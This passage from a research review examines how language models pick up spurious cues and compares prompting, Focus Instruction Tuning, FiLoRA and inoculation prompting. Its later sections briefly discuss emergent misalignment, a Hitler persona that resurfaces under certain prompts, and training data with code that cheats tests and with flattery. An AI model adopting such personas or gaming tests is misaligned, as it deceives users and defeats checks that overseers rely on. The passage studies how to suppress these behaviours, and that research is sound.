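GPT-4o's 26-point gain on the hard images is less impressive than it looks. Random guessing would score 40.7% on them, and GPT-4o started so low because the set consists of questions it had already got wrong. Almost any change of prompt would correct some of those errors. The warning raised the other two models' scores by about 14 points. On the generated images, GPT-4o gained 15 points, but step-by-step reasoning alone could account for about 5 of them. The 1.9-point loss on ordinary images is small enough to be chance.

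A gain of roughly 15 points is still useful, since adding the warning takes almost no effort. To show that the warning reduced reliance on the misleading feature, Yang and colleagues would also need to measure its effect on the generated images without that feature. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may respond differently.

Training had a larger effect. The researchers used LoRA at rank 16 to train Qwen-2.5-7B on generated images with misleading features, then tested it on kinds of cue absent from the training data. Accuracy on hard images rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but on ordinary images it fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to attend to the whole scene, and that the drop on ordinary images shows how much it normally depends on shortcuts.

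The model might instead have learned to avoid the most tempting answer. The guessing rate of 40.7% would fit a set in which about 63% of the questions have two options and the rest have four. On such a set, a model that ruled out the tempting answer and guessed among the others would score about 75%. Doing the same on ordinary images would lower its accuracy, because the tempting answer is usually right.

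An earlier experiment with GPT-3 shows how an instruction can overcorrect. Si and colleagues used questions about people from different social groups, some of which gave too little information to answer. Their prompt included eight worked examples, all giving stereotyped answers to such questions. GPT-3 correctly declined to choose in only 2.6% of unclear cases. This rose to 96.6% when they added an instruction to treat people equally and choose "unknown" when information was missing. But accuracy on questions with a clear answer fell from 97.3% to 51.5%, and the measured bias on those questions didn't fall (3.2 before, 3.8 after). The instruction seems mainly to have made GPT-3 answer "unknown" more often.

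### Cues planted in worked examples

The planted dates showed how easily a model can learn an accidental cue through LoRA. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted cues in the prompt instead. They added either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." to whichever of the four worked examples had one label, then added the same text to test reviews with the other label. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost on film reviews (SST2) and product reviews.

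| Model | SST2 accuracy without the cue | SST2, word | SST2, sentence | Product reviews, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90.1% | 5.8 | 21.8 | 49.8 |
| OPT-2.7B | 86.1% | 0.8 | 27.4 | 58.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 93.5% | 8.5 | 23.6 | 49.2 |
| OPT-13B | 96.0% | 20.6 | 33.7 | 34.6 |

This design measures reliance well because the cue points to the wrong answer in every altered test review. Adding the cue only to the worked examples changed the OPT models' accuracy by less than 5 points, and adding it only to the test reviews changed accuracy by less than 4. These controls rule out simple distraction, so the models must have connected the cue with a label.

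Tang and colleagues also conclude that larger models copy such cues more. That holds on SST2 when the smallest OPT model is compared with the largest. On product reviews, the largest model lost the most accuracy with the planted word (24.4 points) but the least with the planted sentence. Even with the planted sentence, OPT-13B classified about 62% of the SST2 reviews correctly, whereas after LoRA training the planted dates overrode the opinion in almost every review where the two conflicted. The set-ups differ too much for a precise comparison, but four worked examples clearly influenced the model less than LoRA training did.

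In a thesis, Mateos Salles got a different result with images. The worked examples given to Phi-3.5-vision were CIFAR10 images with coloured patches, and their captions contained a matching inserted word. The model usually did worse on new images with the right patch than on clean ones, although it should have done better if it had learned to use the patches.

The thesis concludes that the model does not readily learn such shortcuts from its prompt. This is reasonable for shortcuts that raise accuracy, but it doesn't rule out reliance on the patches. Patches lowered accuracy by up to 6 points even when the worked examples were clean, so the model could have learned a link between patch and class that was too weak to offset the distraction. Mismatched patches, like the mismatched text that Tang and colleagues used, would be a more sensitive test. The experiment also used only one model, and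 in some conditions it had to connect ten patches with ten classes.

Scoring can also make a model appear to rely on a cue. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tested Gemma and Llama models on several kinds of cue, including misleading worked examples. The models often answered every worked example before the test question, and the scoring program took the first answer as the final one. Correcting this lowered the original Gemma model's average on held-out cases from 0.596 to 0.546. As the title indicates, training the models to resist cues made them follow cues less without teaching them which ones deserve attention.

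### What a prompt can change

According to several accounts of in-context learning, worked examples mostly bring out what a model has already learned. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as activating the relevant knowledge stored in the weights. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) cites work that treats the examples as evidence about which previously learned concept applies, much as Genewein and colleagues did with coin flips.

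On this account, suppose a model considers two rules for labelling reviews. One follows the opinion and the other follows a planted word. Then

odds after the examples = odds before × (fit of the opinion rule / fit of the word rule)

If both rules predict every label in the prompt, they fit equally well, so a model that starts at 20 to 1 in favour of the opinion stays there however many such examples the prompt contains. Suppose the prompt also includes one example where the word points to the wrong label. If each rule allows for errors in 10% of labels, the opinion rule fits that example nine times as well (0.9 against 0.1), and the odds become 180 to 1. A single counterexample could therefore be more useful than many ordinary examples.

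This would explain why changing the source of the worked examples made so little difference to LLaMA. It also fits a result in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), where adding worked examples of a different type from the test question lowered accuracy. Those examples were evidence for a slightly different task. But the account does not explain why, in Tang and colleagues' experiments, planting a cue in one of eight worked examples did more damage than planting it in four, even though one example is weaker evidence for the cue.

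The planted sentences also show that a prompt can connect a familiar feature to a label in a way that pretraining never did, but it can't erase an older connection. Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 sentences with two occupations and a pronoun and asked which person the pronoun referred to. After 16 worked examples that all went against gender stereotypes, it was right on 80.8% of new sentences that went against them and 50.8% of those that fitted them. With stereotyped examples, it was right on 42.4% of the sentences that went against stereotypes and 93.4% of those that fitted them. The prompt had reversed the model's preference, but a model still has to recognise a stereotype to choose consistently against it.

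In their questions about social groups, even GPT-3's answers still showed the old preference. After eight worked examples with answers that went against stereotypes, its bias score on ambiguous questions was 23.6, almost the same as the 24.7 after stereotyped ones. The examples had taught it to choose a person instead of answering "unknown", but its choice still followed what it had learned in pretraining.

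A prompt offers no general protection against cues that the base model already uses. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models rely on accidental links between sentence structure and subject matter. Rewording a prompt may avoid triggering such a link, but the link remains in the weights. Because prompting does not change the weights, a shortcut planted in a prompt lasts only as long as the prompt does. Users can also detach a LoRA adapter if they have not merged it into the weights, whereas undoing full fine-tuning requires a copy of the original model. Anyone checking a prompt for planted cues can read its worked examples, but checking an adapter usually requires its training data or tests of its behaviour.

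## Instructions combined with trained adapters

Telling a model to ignore a feature may do nothing. In *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions that invite social stereotypes. The model answered 53.4% correctly with an ordinary prompt and 50.8% when told to ignore the social group.

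Fine-tuning can teach a model to follow such instructions. A nearly opposite approach is to name the unwanted cue in an instruction during training and drop the instruction afterwards.

### Labels that change with the instruction

Lamb and colleagues' method, Focus Instruction Tuning (FIT), adds an instruction about features to each training example and changes the label to match. In one experiment, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, using pairs from MNLI. The cue was the kind of text the sentences came from. The researchers assigned a label to each genre: entailment for travel guides, contradiction for government documents and neutral for fiction. A contradictory pair from a travel guide could then appear in training in any of these forms:

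| Instruction | Label the model learns to give |
|---|---|
| None | contradiction |
| Focus on the relationship between the sentences | contradiction |
| Ignore the genre | contradiction |
| Focus on the genre | entailment |

The loss is the usual fine-tuning loss, −ln p(label | instruction, input). The researchers trained the models with LoRA at rank 16 and tested them on four sets in which the genre's label was right 10% to 90% of the time or the genres had swapped labels. The table gives average accuracy over these sets. In the last column, an answer is correct if it matches the genre's label.

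| Model and training | No instruction | Ignore genre | Focus on genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 67.9% | 68.2% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, true labels only | 88.0% | 87.9% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FIT | 87.2% | 86.5% | 92.9% |
| Vicuna-13B, true labels only | 89.2% | 89.1% | 33.7% |
| Vicuna-13B, FIT | 80.3% | 78.1% | 89.4% |

FIT clearly taught the models to switch features on request. But it did not make them better at ignoring the genre than plain LoRA training on the true labels did, and it lowered Vicuna's accuracy by 9 to 11 points. With the instruction to ignore the genre, accuracy varied little between the test sets after either kind of training, so neither set of models relied much on the genre.

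Plain LoRA did so well because the cue did not predict the true label in the training data. Lamb and colleagues balanced the data so that each genre's label was right only a third of the time, which is chance for three labels. They also balanced the cues in a test that inserted the words "Pineapple" and "Bayesian" into film reviews. Llama reached 95.0% in that test with FIT and an instruction to ignore the word, and 95.2% with plain training. A harder test would make the genre predict the true label in most training examples, as the planted dates did, and check whether the instruction still stopped the model from relying on the genre.

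FIT looks more robust than this when compared with the baselines in the main part of the paper. One baseline was trained on the same changed labels without the instructions, so identical inputs could have different labels with nothing to indicate which one applied. Llama trained this way had an accuracy of 70.0% when given no instruction.

### Cues absent from training

FIT models were more than 80% accurate when instructed to ignore new genres. They could not follow an instruction to focus on a new genre, because training had not shown which label went with it.

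The questions about social groups are a better test, because pretraining has already taught the model the stereotypes. Lamb and colleagues trained on six kinds of bias, such as gender, and held out three others. When told to ignore the bias, Llama answered 99.6% of questions correctly for the trained kinds and 97.9% for the held-out kinds. When told to follow it, Llama gave the stereotyped answer 94.3% of the time for the trained kinds and 83.2% for the held-out kinds, so it had evidently learned something general about "focus" and "ignore". But plain training on the true labels reached 98.9% accuracy on the held-out kinds. FIT's advantage was again that instructions could control whether the model used the stereotypes; it didn't reduce reliance on them more than plain training did.

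Control was weaker for features that overlap. In a test based on HANS, the researchers held out one form of word overlap, in which the second sentence is a continuous stretch of the first. Every such pair also fits the broader word-overlap rule, which the model had seen in training. Llama followed instructions about the held-out rule less accurately, perhaps because it could not distinguish that rule from the ones it had seen in training.

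Ten paraphrases of each type of instruction gave almost the same results. Wording mattered more for the prompts that Weber and colleagues tried on untrained models.

### FiLoRA's separate updates

Chung, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FiLoRA*, give each kind of evidence its own LoRA update. One update is for semantic content, for example, and another for visual appearance. An instruction I sets how strongly each update contributes:

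W' = W + Σ g(I)ΔW

The sum has one term for each kind of evidence, with its own rank-8 ΔW and its own gate g(I) between 0 and 1. A small network computes the gates from the instruction. They are the same in every layer and do not depend on the input. For example, if "focus on the plot" sets the semantic gate to 0.9 and the appearance gate to 0.2, the weights become W + 0.9ΔW(semantic) + 0.2ΔW(appearance).

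Both updates act on the same matrices and receive the same inputs, so nothing in this formula makes the appearance update respond to appearance. Any specialisation has to come from training, and Chung and colleagues encourage it in two ways.

The first is to swap labels, much as FIT does. In one task, the model has to name a film's genre from its poster and plot summary. The researchers asked a frozen vision-language model to predict the genre from colours, typography and layout alone, and used its predictions as the training labels whenever the instruction emphasised the spurious cues. These predictions matched the true labels 68% of the time on the film data, and 61% and 59% of the time on two datasets of emotional speech. The new labels are therefore noisy, and the researchers acknowledge that the labelling model may have used some of the evidence it was supposed to ignore.

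The second is a small extra loss term that rewards gates for moving in the intended direction. Gate movement is therefore weak evidence that the method works.

### Gate sensitivity and reliance

Chung and colleagues' main measure is how much the model's prediction responds to a small change in a gate:

sensitivity = average of |∂ ln p(y | x, I) / ∂g|

Here x is the input and y is the target label.

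| Sensitivity to | Instruction to focus on core features | Neutral instruction | Instruction to ignore core features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core gates | 0.184 | 0.112 | 0.069 |
| Spurious gates | 0.071 | 0.098 | 0.153 |
| Ratio of core to spurious | 2.59 | 1.14 | 0.45 |

The instruction changes which updates most influence the prediction. This is different from reliance, which is how the prediction changes when a feature of the input changes.

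One reason is that the frozen base weights can use a feature without going through any gate. Suppose a model scores a film for "horror" as

score = 2c + 0.5 × g(appearance) × c + g(semantic) × s

where c is 1 for a dark poster and −1 for a bright one, and s is 1 for a frightening plot and −1 for a cheerful one. The sensitivity of the score to the semantic gate is 1 and to the appearance gate 0.5, a ratio of 2 in favour of the core feature. Now set the semantic gate to 1 and the appearance gate to 0. Changing the plot moves the score by 2, but changing the poster moves it by 4. The model relies twice as much on the poster, even with the appearance gate fully closed.

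The scale of a gate is also arbitrary. Doubling an update and halving its gate leaves the model's output unchanged but doubles the sensitivity. The choice of scale affects comparisons between core and spurious gates more than comparisons of the same gate under different instructions. The ratio also varies by dataset. Under neutral instructions, it was 0.69 for film posters and 1.27 for one of the speech datasets.

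Chung and colleagues tested whether the choice of groups matters by replacing the groups based on evidence. The ratio fell from 2.47 to 1.53 with groups based on parts of the network, and to 1.08 with random groups. Meaningful groups therefore help the instructions separate the updates, although the experiment measures gates, not responses to the input.

FiLoRA was also used to write image captions. The model described a girl in a bright blue shirt on black rollerskates when instructed to focus on appearance, and a person on skates with a phone when instructed to avoid it. The captions mention different things, but the model must have used visual appearance to recognise the skates in both cases.

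### Comparison with full fine-tuning and LoRA

In one experiment, Chung and colleagues removed spurious features from the input and checked how often each model's prediction stayed the same. They also suppressed the features gradually and tracked accuracy. On all three datasets, FiLoRA's predictions were more stable than those of full fine-tuning, plain LoRA or prompting alone, and its accuracy fell more slowly. The results have no error bars.

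This is the right kind of test for reliance, but the methods were probably not trained with the same information. FiLoRA was trained on labels that showed what the spurious cues alone would predict, paired with instructions about when to use those cues. Chung and colleagues do not say that the baselines were given these labels or instructions. If full fine-tuning and LoRA were trained only on the true labels, they could not learn which of two predictive features the researchers considered spurious.

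The paper lacks a baseline that trains a single ordinary LoRA update on the same instructions and swapped labels, which is essentially FIT. If that baseline were as stable as FiLoRA, the training data would explain the stability, not the gates. Full fine-tuning also needs the same data and its own learning rate. The paper describes one training configuration for all experiments and lists rates only for FiLoRA's parts (0.0002 for the updates and 0.0001 for the network that reads the instructions). A rate of 0.0002 would be high for full fine-tuning. The experiment therefore can't show that FiLoRA's design makes a model rely less on spurious cues than the other methods do.

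### Naming the cue only during training

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during fine-tuning that asks for the unwanted behaviour found in the training data, and it leaves the labels unchanged. When the model is later used without the instruction, it shows less of that behaviour than it would after ordinary training. Two groups working at the same time published the idea in October 2025.

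In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the technique on a spurious cue. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, giving it each review along with a list of the topics mentioned. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on the topic would do badly. One inoculation prompt was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."

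The researchers tested six such prompts, training at least ten models per condition. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost in ordinary training on the biased data. Even the worst did substantially better than ordinary training followed by a test prompt stating that any review could have any score. Instructions that named a different topic, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well. In a second version, food was the cue and the model's input included no list of topics, and inoculation again beat the baselines.

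The instruction had to describe the cue accurately. Telling the model that reviews in the ambiance category score higher worked better than ordering it to score them higher. Naming the category also worked better than referring loosely to reviews "about ambiance".

Before training, Wichers and colleagues also measured how strongly each prompt made the model use the cue. They took accuracy on data with the training pattern and subtracted accuracy on data with the reverse pattern, which gives a form of group gap. This gap had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy after inoculation, though that figure comes from a small number of prompts. In three other settings, involving flattery, toxic replies and code that cheats on tests, the correlations were between 0.57 and 0.69. The measure offers a way to choose a prompt without training a model with each one.

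### Why an instruction could prevent learning

The proposed explanation is that training changes a model only where its answers differ from the labels. If the instruction already makes the model score ambiance reviews highly, the ambiance cue explains little of the remaining error. To reduce that error, the model must learn to tell a 3 from a 4, or a 0 from a 2, which requires using the opinion in the review.

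Wichers and colleagues put this into a formula. In simpler notation,

R(after) = R(before) + k × [R(labels) − R(instruction)]

R(before) and R(after) are the model's reliance on the cue before and after training, when the prompt omits the instruction. R(labels) is the reliance that fits the training labels, and R(instruction) is the reliance the instruction produces before training. k is the share of the learned change that remains when the prompt omits the instruction.

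For example, suppose that reliance is measured as a group gap, the untrained model's gap is 10 points, fitting the labels requires a gap of 80, and k is 0.9. An irrelevant instruction leaves the untrained model's gap at 10, so after training, the gap without the instruction is 10 + 0.9 × 70 = 73. If the instruction raises the untrained model's gap to 60, the final gap is 28. If it raises the gap to 80, the final gap is 10, so the model learns nothing about the cue. If it raised the gap above 80, training would push reliance below its original level. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini on traits such as brevity and playfulness, this overshoot occurred in one case, and k was usually close to 1.

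The formula also predicts that if an instruction brings out the core feature along with the cue, the model will learn neither. When the researchers inoculated against playfulness in data that was also meant to teach empathy, the model learned neither trait, because playful answers tend to be empathetic.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) offers much the same explanation, that the instruction makes the data less surprising. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capitals. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish but not in capitals.

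Another experiment shows that the meaning of the prompt matters. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the direct instruction, though a similar prompt for a character who wrote in capitals was less effective. They also reduced emergent misalignment by calling the model a malicious assistant during training. GRASP reduces emergent misalignment too, but doesn't require anyone to describe it.

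### Where inoculation fails

Training with any fixed prompt can make what a model learns depend on that prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even arbitrary training prompts can keep learned traits from appearing when the prompt is removed. This corresponds to a low k in the formula. With k at 0.3, the irrelevant instruction in the example above would give a gap of 31 instead of 73, which would look like successful inoculation, but the model would also lose most of what it had learned about the task.

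Riché and Warncke could not determine how much of the published effect this explains, and the share seems to depend heavily on the set-up. This explanation can't account for most of the restaurant result, because instructions about the wrong topic were also fixed prompts and did much worse. Varying the wording of the inoculation prompt sometimes restored wanted traits, but often made the method much worse at suppressing unwanted ones.

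The suppressed behaviour can also come back. When the test prompt included an instruction to rely on ambiance, the inoculated restaurant model did so more than an ordinarily trained one. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the unwanted trait was a Hitler persona. It returned under the training prompt and under prompts with similar or opposite meanings, including "Never adopt any unexpected characters". For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data reduced misaligned answers under the original prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%.

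Replacing the instruction with an invented word does not avoid the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a special token to mark the unwanted behaviour. After fine-tuning on risky advice, every prompt resembling the training prompts raised misalignment, even without the token, although the same prompts had made no difference before that fine-tuning. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a remedy that treats the inoculation prompt as a planted trigger. The remedy restores the prompt and trains the model to answer as it does when the prompt is absent.

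Small changes in wording can also matter. In Wichers and colleagues' flattery experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". In preliminary tests on code and toxic replies, the protection seemed to weaken with longer training, perhaps because the model gradually stopped following the instruction in its original sense. The method also requires someone to know the cue in advance.

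Neither group's main experiments compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, which would be useful because the methods may differ in k. LoRA tied a learned cue more closely to the training prompt when a preference for cats depended on the word "Qwen". If it does the same here, inoculation might appear to work better with LoRA but leave the cue easier to reactivate.
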